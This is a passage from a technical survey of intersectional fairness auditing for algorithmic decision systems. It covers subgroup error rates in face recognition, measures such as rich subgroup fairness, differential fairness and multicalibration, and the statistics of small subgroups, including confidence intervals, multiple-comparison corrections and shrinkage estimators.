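| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for between 61% and 72% of each program's errors. If the subgroups had appeared in the same proportions as in the government benchmark, the same Microsoft program would have had an overall error rate of about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

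Separate results by sex and by skin type reveal a problem but don't show which subgroup it mainly affects. Face++ was wrong on 16.5% of darker faces but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, slightly less than its error rate for lighter-skinned men. Nearly all of its errors on darker faces were on women. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments don't fully explain this pattern, because it also appeared among the South African members alone, whose photographs were of consistent quality.

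All three companies soon released new versions. A repeat of the test in August 2018 found that the difference in error rates between the best and worst subgroups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women but made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The test used the same photographs as before, so the gains may not carry over fully to other faces.

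In IBM's own test of its new version, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.5%, compared with 17% in the outside test. IBM had counted only answers for which the program's confidence was above 99%.

### What single-attribute results can still show

The gap between two groups defined by a single attribute sets a minimum for the largest gap between their subgroups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, at least one subgroup of men must have a rate of 50% or more, and at least one subgroup of women must have a rate of 40% or less. The largest gap between subgroups is therefore at least 10 percentage points. It also follows that if all the smallest subgroups have equal rates, every larger group has the same rate. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves a version of this for its own measure, which limits the ratio between any two subgroups' rates.

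The guarantee doesn't work in the other direction. As *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes, equalising the rates on every attribute separately places no limit on the gap between subgroups. What can limit it is a group rate close to 0% or 100%, or a subgroup that makes up most of its group. If a subgroup is a share s of a group whose selection rate is r, its own rate cannot be lower than

(r − (1 − s)) ÷ s

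If a tool selects 90% of women, and half of the women it assesses are Black, it must select at least 80% of Black women. If it selects only 50% of women, it could be rejecting all of the Black women. If women over 60 make up 5% of the women assessed, the tool could reject all of them and still select 90% of women overall.

*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) shows when single-attribute results are enough to calculate the subgroup gap exactly. The attributes must be independent of each other among all applicants, among those selected and among those rejected. The ratio of the lowest to the highest subgroup selection rate is then the product of the same ratios for each attribute. With ratios of 0.9 for sex and 0.85 for race, the subgroup ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold even though each attribute passes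 on its own.

In the example with Black men and white women, sex and race are independent in the population but not among the people selected, because every selected man is Black and every selected woman is white. Multiplying the ratios for sex and race gives 1 × 1 = 1, but the true ratio is zero for both Black women and white men.

The résumé tool in New York's audit rules shows a milder failure. Its ratios are 0.979 for women and 0.843 for Black applicants. Multiplying them gives an expected ratio of 0.83 for Black women, which would be the lowest. Their actual ratio is 0.876, and the lowest is 0.789, for Native American women.

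Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet their conditions, so they also prove a bound that allows for dependence between attributes. It takes the logarithm of each ratio, so that multiplication becomes addition, and adds a margin for error:

subgroup gap ≤ sum of single-attribute gaps + 2√2 × s* ÷ √δ

Here s* measures how far the attributes are from independence. The bound covers all but a fraction δ of comparisons between randomly drawn people, so it may not hold for the smallest subgroups. The bound is also loose. Even with perfect parity on every attribute, an s* of 0.1 and a δ of 10%, it guarantees only that the ratios in the other 90% of comparisons exceed about 0.41.

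One test of the method used 1990 US census data covering 2.5 million people, a model that predicted poverty, and sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum of the single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to the true subgroup gap, while the guaranteed bounds were much higher. Treating some attributes jointly, where each combination had enough people, improved the estimate. On artificial data with ten attributes, however, the single-attribute gaps averaged out to almost zero, so their sum was useless as an estimate.

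Sometimes an analyst can't calculate rates for even a single attribute, because the organisation never recorded it. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. Census data can show how occupation and ethnicity are related. The paper's method generates combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, calculates the ratio of approval rates for each, and reports the lowest and highest ratios.

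In 25,000 simulated cases, the true ratio always fell within that range. The average of the possible ratios was off by only 0.01 on average, but errors in individual cases were much larger, with a spread of 0.41. An error that large could easily move an estimate across the four-fifths threshold. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as more are added.

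## Can every subgroup be checked?

Parity on each attribute separately guarantees little about subgroups. The most direct check is to calculate every subgroup's selection rate, which an analyst can do in a spreadsheet for the 14 subgroups in New York's résumé example. Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, so researchers have looked for ways to find the worst-treated subgroup without listing them all.

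### How quickly subgroups multiply

Multiplying the number of categories in each attribute gives the number of subgroups that combine every attribute. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) consider a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups. Adding five age bands would raise the total to 12,960.

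An analyst may also want to check partial combinations, such as Black women of all ages. Each attribute then gets an extra "any" option, and the total is the product of the numbers of options, minus one for the combination that covers everyone. Sex and race in New York's example give 3 × 8 − 1 = 23, which is the 14 subgroups plus nine single-attribute groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 59,048 groups, and 20 give about 3.5 billion.

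*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of groups and subgroups in US Census Bureau survey data from California. One dataset with four protected attributes has 1,229. Another with 12 attributes has 56,008,799, or about 400 for each of its 138,554 people. A computer can still count that many, but ten more yes-or-no attributes would multiply the total by 59,049. Attributes such as income have no fixed categories, so an analyst could keep dividing them indefinitely.

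### Weighting each gap by subgroup size

The definition that Kearns and colleagues propose for a large family of subgroups sets a limit, γ (gamma), on each subgroup's size-weighted gap, or score. For a subgroup g, the condition is:

g's share of the population × |overall selection rate − g's selection rate| ≤ γ

The system satisfies the definition if no subgroup in the family has a score above γ. The family can include single-attribute groups too. In New York's résumé example, where the overall selection rate is 47.5%, the scores look like this:

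| | People | Selection rate | Gap from overall rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American women | 17 | 41.2% | 6.4 points | 0.0004 |
| Black men | 226 | 42.0% | 5.5 points | 0.0048 |
| White men | 412 | 52.2% | 4.7 points | 0.0075 |
| All white applicants | 797 | 51.7% | 4.2 points | 0.0129 |

The weighting reverses the order. Native American women have the largest gap of the four groups but by far the smallest score. The tool selected about one fewer Native American woman, 12 fewer Black men and 33 more white applicants than the overall rate would predict. Each group's score is that difference divided by the total number of applicants, 2,571.

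The weighting keeps a subgroup's score stable even when its selection rate is not. One more selection among the 17 Native American women would raise their rate by nearly 6 percentage points but change their score by less than 0.0004. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough records, the scores in a sample are close to the true scores for every subgroup in the family at once. When subgroups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially.

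The drawback is that very small subgroups get almost no protection. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a subgroup whose population share is below γ can never break the limit, however badly the system treats its members. If the résumé tool rejected all 17 Native American women, their score would be only about 0.003, lower than the score for Black men.

Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that the weighting can discourage developers from collecting data. In their example, a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the subgroup's share rises to 20% while the accuracy figures stay the same, the score is 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). The model now looks much less fair, although it treats nobody worse. A developer could also improve the score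 by leaving members of the subgroup out of the data.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* makes a similar objection, but acknowledges that a utilitarian could defend the weighting because reducing unfairness for a large group helps more people. I think the statistical argument and the objection are compatible because they concern different uses of the score.

A low score means that the gap affects a small share of the population. The system may still treat the subgroup unfairly, so an auditor who reports weighted scores should also publish the unweighted rates.

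### Auditing as prediction

Finding the subgroup with the highest score is a familiar machine learning problem, that of predicting the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. Suppose a system selects half of all applicants. If it selects every subgroup at the same rate, knowing someone's sex, race and age doesn't help predict the decision, and no rule based on these attributes will be right more than half the time.

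Now suppose one subgroup makes up 20% of applicants and has a selection rate of 80%, which leaves a rate of 42.5% for everyone else. A simple rule is to guess "selected" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else. The rule is right for 80% of the members and 57.5% of the others, or 62% of all applicants. The subgroup's score is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the rule's accuracy is 12 percentage points above chance, exactly twice the score.

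Conversely, any rule that guesses the decisions with 62% accuracy divides people into those it marks "selected" and those it marks "rejected", and each set has a score of 0.06. The most accurate rule in a family therefore identifies the subgroup with the highest score. If the system selects more or fewer than half of applicants, the auditor has to weight the errors so that selected and rejected people count equally overall.

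Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance whenever a given family of rules contains one, without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. Earlier research had shown that this is hard even for simple families, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. So under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can audit every possible dataset for such subgroups.

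This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often do well on real data even though similar worst-case results apply to them. The equivalence also holds for each dataset separately. If logistic regression, for example, finds a good rule for predicting the decisions in a particular dataset, it has also found a subgroup that is badly treated or unusually favoured. The auditor needs only the decisions and the protected attributes, so a company can keep its other data secret.

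If an audit finds a disparity in a subgroup, anyone with the data can easily confirm it by calculating that subgroup's selection rate. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, since the method may have missed a subgroup that was treated worse than those it found.

### Training against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor to train fairer classifiers, in a contest with a "learner":

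1. The learner trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the highest score.
3. If that score is above γ, the auditor adds a penalty for the subgroup's gap.
4. The learner trains a new classifier that minimises errors and penalties together, and the auditor searches again, this time auditing the mixture of all the classifiers so far.

The final system picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision. In the ideal case, the contest produces the most accurate mixture of classifiers that keeps every subgroup within the limit. One version provably gets close to this mixture in a reasonable number of rounds if the learner and the auditor each solve their task perfectly. The experiments used a simpler version with a weaker guarantee, with linear regression for both the learner and the auditor.

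In the first experiment, the classifier used 122 features to predict which of 1,994 US communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor could define subgroups with any weighted sum of 18 protected attributes, mostly the communities' racial make-up and incomes by race. It compared false positive rates instead of selection rates, so it searched for groups of low-crime communities that the classifier often labelled high-crime. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with a worst score of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness that the auditor could detect. Always predicting low crime would give 30% error.

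The follow-up paper *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) added three datasets about law students, school pupils and adults' incomes. In the crime data, the method cut the worst score from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a tenth of the population, that cut is equivalent to reducing a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

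The follow-up also tested whether subgroup methods are necessary, by training other classifiers to equalise false positive rates on each protected attribute separately. These classifiers had much worse subgroup scores on three of the four datasets, but did almost as well on the law school data. Having few protected attributes doesn't explain this exception, because the income data had only three and still showed a large difference.

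On the income data, the contest was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds, although it had produced some useful classifiers. To see whether the auditor was missing anything, the researchers reduced the crime data to two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and checked a grid of 400 subgroups directly. At the start, 61% of the subgroups had scores above 0.02. By round 7 the bias had reversed direction, and by round 1,301 every score was below 0.0028.

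These results are encouraging, but the datasets were small (396 to 2,053 records), and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they used for training. The experiments therefore don't show how well the gains carry over to new people. The researchers leave the choice between accuracy and fairness to policymakers, since the stakes differ across uses such as advertising and criminal sentencing.

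### Limiting the ratio between subgroups

Differential fairness, the measure that *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proposes, drops the size weighting and uses ratios. For every pair of subgroups i and j, and for each possible outcome, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | i) ÷ P(outcome | j) ≤ e^ε

where e is about 2.718 and a smaller ε (epsilon) means a fairer system. A four-fifths ratio corresponds to an ε of 0.223. New York's résumé tool has an ε of 0.237, because its selection rate for white men is 1.27 times its rate for Native American women. If the tool rejected all 17 of those women, no value of ε would be large enough. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) singles out this protection of subgroups of any size as what distinguishes the measure from others.

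Counting rejections as well as selections can make a large difference to ε. In the paper's example, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test, and two groups have average scores of 10 and 12. The employer hires 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of 3. But it rejects 69% of the first group and only 7% of the second, a ratio of more than 10, and this larger ratio determines ε.

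A limit that holds for the full combinations of attributes also holds for broader groups, so an analyst with ten yes-or-no attributes has to check 1,024 subgroups instead of 59,048. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) extend the measure to true and false positive rates and prove that checking the full combinations is enough there too.

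The number of full combinations still grows exponentially, and the ratio is very sensitive to small subgroups. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the counts so that no rate is zero. If the résumé tool rejected all 17 Native American women, adding 1 to both the selected and the rejected counts would make the largest ratio about 10, while adding 0.1 would make it about 90. Němeček and colleagues object that with many attributes, the choice of constant determines the result.

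*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* also reports experiments with classifiers trained to reduce ε. On census income data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%, and the largest ratio between subgroups, calculated from predicted probabilities, fell from 5.2 to 1.5. For the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, the largest ratio fell only from 8.3 to 5.0. Results were better on the COMPAS data, where the largest ratio for decisions fell from 2.5 to 1.2 and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6%.

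### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three co-authors independently proposed multicalibration, which applies to systems that predict probabilities. Kearns and colleagues explain that a predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the people with a prediction of 0.7 have a favourable true label. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every subgroup in a large family. If a hiring tool gives some women over 60 a prediction of 0.7, about 70% of them should be suitable, and the same should be true of young Black men with that prediction.

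Multicalibration's training method also relies on a learner that can search the family of subgroups, so it faces the same computational difficulty. Unlike statistical parity, multicalibration requires true labels and allows selection rates to differ where base rates do. It protects subgroups against inaccurate predictions, but not against labels that record past discrimination.

### Exact search

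Mixed-integer optimisation can find the worst subgroup and prove that none is worse. Němeček and colleagues give each attribute value, such as "female" or "aged 40–49", a variable that is 1 if the value is part of the subgroup's description and 0 if it isn't. A solver then searches for the combination with the highest score. It can rule out many combinations at once by showing that none of them could score higher than the best one found so far.

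The researchers also prove that the highest-scoring subgroup is the one whose share of the people selected differs most from its share of the people rejected. In New York's example, white applicants are 33.7% of those selected and 28.5% of those rejected, the largest difference for any group or subgroup in the table.

They tested the method on five California census datasets, using samples of 50,000 people and the true labels in place of a model's decisions. For subgroups defined by combinations of attribute values, the solver found the worst one and proved that it was the worst. For subgroups defined by weighted sums, it ran out of time before proving that its answers were the worst, but it consistently found larger violations than GerryFair, the software version of the Kearns auditor. GerryFair could therefore approve a system that exceeds the limit.

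Němeček and colleagues also use the solver for training. Each time it finds a candidate classifier, they search for a subgroup above the limit and, if there is one, add a constraint for it that the solver must satisfy. In the main experiments, the solver never needed more than 47 of these constraints, even with millions of subgroups. The classifiers kept false positive scores within the limit on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On new data, the scores for combinations of attribute values sometimes exceeded the limit, but mostly by less than half the limit.

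The method is slow for complex models, and the researchers mainly trained linear classifiers, with a four-hour time limit. The method also weights subgroups by size in the same way as Kearns and colleagues, so a proof that no subgroup exceeds the unfairness limit still offers little protection to very small ones.

### Who decides which subgroups count

No system can be fair to every conceivable set of people. As Kearns and colleagues note, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Someone must therefore choose a family of subgroups before the audit, and that choice can decide the result.

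Their example is Facebook's 2017 policy on hate speech, which protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes. The list included race, sex, religious affiliation and serious disability, but not age. Black women therefore counted as a protected group. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the rules, pointed out in its headline that they protected white men but not Black children.

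The relevant attributes also vary by country and by type of decision. Himmelreich and colleagues give the examples of Hungarian Roma in the housing market, French people of Maghrebi origin in the job market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. An audit that used New York's categories would miss the first two groups.

Subgroups defined by weighted sums can take account of exact ages and incomes, but they may be hard to interpret. In one census dataset, the worst combination that Němeček and colleagues found was white women, whereas the worst weighted sum was a formula with 18 coefficients. Simple combinations are easier to act on and to explain to the people affected, but they depend on the choice of age bands.

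Some attributes that matter may not be in the data. Němeček and colleagues give the example of caregiving, which contributes to the pay gap between men and women. If an employer corrects for sex without recording who is a caregiver, the correction could leave male caregivers worse off.

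## How far can a rate computed on a small subgroup be trusted?

In New York's résumé example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%. That rate is exact for those 17 people, but an auditor usually wants to know how often the tool would select Native American women in general, and 17 decisions are weak evidence about that. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from 18% to 65%.

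The impact ratio of 0.79 is just as uncertain. Selecting one more Native American woman would raise it to 0.90. Even if white men's rate of 52.2% were known exactly, the interval for the ratio would run from 0.34 to 1.24, so the data are compatible both with severe discrimination against these women and with a tool that favours them.

### Sampling error and sample size

The interval comes from the standard error, which measures how much a rate typically varies from one sample to another:

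standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a selection rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people, so halving the error takes four times as many people. For the 17 women, the standard error is √(0.412 × 0.588 ÷ 17), or about 12 percentage points. For the 412 white men, it is only 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate.

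The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of the groups' squared standard errors. Native American women's rate is 11 points below white men's, with an interval from 35 points below to 13 points above. Black applicants' rate is 8 points below white applicants', with an interval from 2 to 14 points below. The four-fifths rule flags the ratio of 0.79 for Native American women but not the ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, even though the evidence of a real gap is much stronger for Black applicants.

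An auditor can also work out in advance how many people a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ gap²

If one group's true rate is 50%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 385 people in each group, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,560. No subgroup in the résumé example has close to 1,560 people. To detect a 10-point gap from the white men in that example, a subgroup would need about 365 people, and only white women have that many.

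### Why the largest gap is usually overstated

Suppose a tool selects every subgroup at a true rate of 50%, and an auditor observes 50 people from each. The observed rates will still differ by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest will average about 8 points with two subgroups, 22 points with ten and 35 points with 100. The highest and lowest rates belong to the subgroups with the largest chance errors in each direction, and large errors are more likely to occur when there are more subgroups.

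*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six common summary scores, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the average gap. In simulations of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, every score overstated the true disparity. The error grew with the number of groups, so a model could look less fair by language (40 categories) than by age (15 categories) even if the true disparities were the same. A developer might then work on the wrong attribute, or give up accuracy to close a gap that doesn't exist.

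The researchers recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates, because its error has a simple correction:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

In the résumé example, the observed variance across the 14 subgroups is 0.0013 and the average squared standard error is 0.0034. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the estimated variance of the true rates is zero, and chance alone could explain the whole spread. That doesn't prove the true rates are equal, because the three smallest subgroups contribute about two-thirds of the noise, enough to hide the gap between Black and white applicants.

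It is hard to put a reliable interval around such a score. A popular method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. This resampling adds to the chance variation already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates, so the true variance was zero. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never included zero, even with the correction above. With a second correction, for the resampling itself, over 99% of the intervals included the true variance, as did 93% to 95% when the true rates differed.

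The choice of method also changed the conclusion on real data. The researchers trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero for both.

### What correcting for many comparisons costs

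An auditor who tests 14 subgroups at the 5% level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the tool treats everyone equally and the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but each test then needs stronger evidence, and therefore more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, each group would need roughly these numbers:

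| True rates | One comparison | 14 comparisons | 91 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 690 | 905 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 2,805 | 3,675 |

As more subgroups are tested, the number of people needed in each grows slowly, but the total grows quickly. Testing each of the 2,592 subgroups in the European audit described earlier once would require about 1,280 people per subgroup to detect a 10-point gap, or 3.3 million in total.

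The correction can also rule out a finding that would otherwise count as statistically significant. The gap between Black and white applicants has a p-value of about 0.008, meaning that if the true rates were equal, about 0.8% of samples would show a gap at least that large. This is convincing if the auditor planned that comparison from the start. But if the auditor tested all 21 pairs of racial groups and picked out this one, the corrected threshold is 0.0024 and the gap is not significant.

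Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction only for subgroups that don't overlap. Its guarantee also holds for overlapping subgroups, such as women and Black women, but the correction is then stricter than necessary because the tests share some of the same people's data.

A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995, tolerates a few false alarms but limits their expected share among the subgroups flagged. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies this method to flagging subgroups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds on the disparities of many subgroups that all hold at once, even for infinite families of subgroups. An auditor can use those bounds to flag some subgroups and to certify that a model performs adequately for others.

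### Estimating a rate from related subgroups

All of these methods judge a subgroup mainly by its own members. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, also use information from people outside the subgroup who share some of its attributes. They trained a model on records from 130 US hospitals to predict which diabetes patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They imagined a hospital that refers the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk to a follow-up care programme. A subgroup's selection rate is the share of its patients who get a referral.

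The researchers drew evaluation sets of 5,000 admissions from a pool of 73,988 and treated the pool's rates as the true rates. One set has 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Combining gender, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 subgroups. Eight of them have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

Structured regression estimates the 32 rates as follows:

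1. Calculate each subgroup's rate in the ordinary way, along with its standard error. Separate error estimates are unreliable for tiny subgroups, so the method estimates one common level of variability from all the data and divides it by each subgroup's size.
2. Describe each subgroup by its features. These include its gender, age band and race, a marker unique to that subgroup, and averages such as its members' number of hospital stays in the previous year.
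3. Fit a formula that predicts each subgroup's rate by adding up an effect for each feature. Subgroups with small standard errors count for more in the fit.
4. Add a penalty for large effects, so that the formula includes an effect only if it improves the predictions enough.
5. Choose the size of the penalty by testing which value best predicts data left out of the fit.

The formula minimises

sum of (predicted rate − observed rate)² ÷ (standard error)² + λ × sum of the absolute effects

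where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the unique markers let the formula match every observed rate exactly, which gives back the ordinary estimates. If λ is very large, every subgroup gets the same rate. In between, the estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 depends largely on what the data show about Hispanic patients, women and people over 80, and departs from that pattern only if the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength".

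The researchers compared the method with four others on selection rates and five other measures, across 20 evaluation sets. One of the four was the ordinary estimate. The James-Stein estimator, which dates from 1961, moves every subgroup's rate towards the overall average by the same proportion. Empirical Bayes moves the rates of small subgroups further than those of large ones. Model-based metrics, a Bayesian method, models the distribution of the system's scores.

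Structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes were all substantially more accurate than the ordinary estimates and model-based metrics, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. The differences among the three were small, though structured regression tended to do best on small subgroups and empirical Bayes was slightly better on large ones.

Structured regression also produced confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but those intervals missed the true value too often.

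The same approach can test whether the differences between subgroups are real. Selection rates varied with patients' demographic attributes even after the researchers accounted for clinical features. The researchers detected no variation in false negative rates, the shares of readmitted patients whom the model had failed to refer. They attribute this to the small samples and warn against treating it as evidence of equal treatment.

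*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) develops a related method and compares error rates instead of selection rates. The method beat structured regression and a James-Stein estimator on two of three datasets, again mostly because it estimated small subgroups better. It can also combine summary statistics from several organisations that use the same model. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error of the ordinary estimates and made the estimates worse in only two places.

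All of these methods gain accuracy by pulling unusual rates towards the average, a process called shrinkage. The empirical Bayes formula shows the effect most simply:

estimate = overall rate + w × (subgroup's rate − overall rate)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + squared standard error)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups. If τ is 4 points in the résumé example, the weight w is 0.73 for the white men but only 0.10 for the 17 Native American women. The women's estimated rate rises from 41.2% to 46.9%, the white men's falls from 52.2% to 50.9%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.92.

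That may well be the best guess with only 17 decisions to go on. But if the tool treats Native American women badly, shrinkage will hide most of the harm. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is, so they consider it extremely important to examine the confidence intervals as well. An auditor should also publish the raw counts, because a company could otherwise present an estimate close to the average as evidence that a subgroup is doing well.

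Counting records instead of people can make any of these estimates look more certain than it is. In a second experiment, Herlihy and colleagues analysed the errors of five speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that the combination of race and gender had an effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects remained. Hiring data raise the same problem when one candidate applies for many jobs.

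### Tests that adapt to the size of the subgroup

Instead of improving the estimate, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, ask whether chance could explain the gap. Their procedure compares a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else, and begins by counting the people selected and rejected in the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the standard-error formula. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test:

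1. Start from a neutral assumption about the four proportions, equivalent to adding one to each count.
2. Generate thousands of sets of proportions that are plausible given the counts.
3. Calculate the gap in selection rates for each set.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of those gaps, and flag the subgroup if the range excludes zero.

Eleven of the 14 subgroups in the résumé example qualify for the standard formula. The other three, including the Native American women, need the Bayesian test. The range for those women runs from roughly 26 points below everyone else to 17 points above, so the procedure wouldn't flag them.

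The standard formula fails for tiny subgroups because it can treat an extreme result as certain. If a tool rejects both members of a subgroup of two, the estimated rate is 0% and so is its standard error. The bootstrap has the same flaw, because resampling two rejections can only ever produce two rejections. The researchers demonstrate this with a model that predicts high incomes from census data. These are the 95% intervals for the gap between each group and everyone else, in percentage points:

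| Group | People | Standard formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

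The first two methods give their narrowest interval for the group of only two girls. The Bayesian interval for that group is suitably wide, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. When the researchers based that assumption on the training data instead, that group's interval shrank to between −24.0 and +1.4 points in one version. The choice of assumption made little difference for the two largest groups.

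Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest subgroup for which any result could count as evidence. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a subgroup of 10 needs at least nine rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because a system that treated everyone equally would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time. Many employers reject far more than 90% of applicants, so their minimum would be higher.

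A fixed threshold for the gap doesn't account for subgroup size. In one small subgroup of defendants in the COMPAS data, a 10-point threshold flagged a violation in about half of 20 random splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result every time. In large groups, the threshold also missed gaps of less than 10 points that chance couldn't plausibly explain. However, the size-adaptive test checks each subgroup separately at the chosen significance level, so an auditor who tests many subgroups still has to correct for the number of tests.

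Bayesian estimates also did best in an earlier experiment by Morina and colleagues. They created artificial data with six subgroups, one of which made up 5% of the people, and tried to recover the largest ratio between two subgroups' rates, which was 19. They compared a Bayesian estimate with the bootstrap and with a simple calculation that adds small constants to the counts. All three approached the true value as the dataset grew, but the Bayesian estimate had the lowest error at every size.

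Bootstrap intervals were generally wider than Bayesian ones on the smaller artificial datasets, which seems to contradict the table. The difference arises because Morina and colleagues resampled the whole dataset, so some samples contained nobody from the small subgroup. If a subgroup has two members, this happens in about 14% of samples, and the added constants then determine the estimate. On census data, the Bayesian intervals were wider. When a subgroup is tiny, a bootstrap interval can therefore be too narrow or too wide, so its width is a poor guide to the real uncertainty.

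### The burden of proof

A significance test starts from the assumption that a system is fair and drops it only if there is enough evidence against it. Himmelreich and colleagues call this the optimist's approach, and contrast it with a pessimist's approach that assumes unfairness until the data rule it out. Both check whether every subgroup reaches an acceptable minimum on some measure, rather than the same level as everyone else. The optimist adds 1.64 standard errors to each subgroup's figure, the pessimist subtracts them, and each reports the lowest result.

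The researchers use accuracy, but any measure where higher is better will work. For the résumé tool's selection rates, the optimist's figure is 47%, which comes from Black men, a large subgroup with a low rate. The pessimist's figure is 22%, which comes from the 17 Native American women. So the optimist can't rule out that the tool selects at least 47% of every subgroup, while the pessimist is confident only that it selects at least 22% of each.

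The choice also affects an organisation's incentive to collect data. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's approach, like weighting gaps by subgroup size, could reward an organisation for collecting less data, because one with very few records on a subgroup will rarely fail the test. Under the pessimist's approach, sparse data count against the organisation, and collecting more is the natural way to improve the score.

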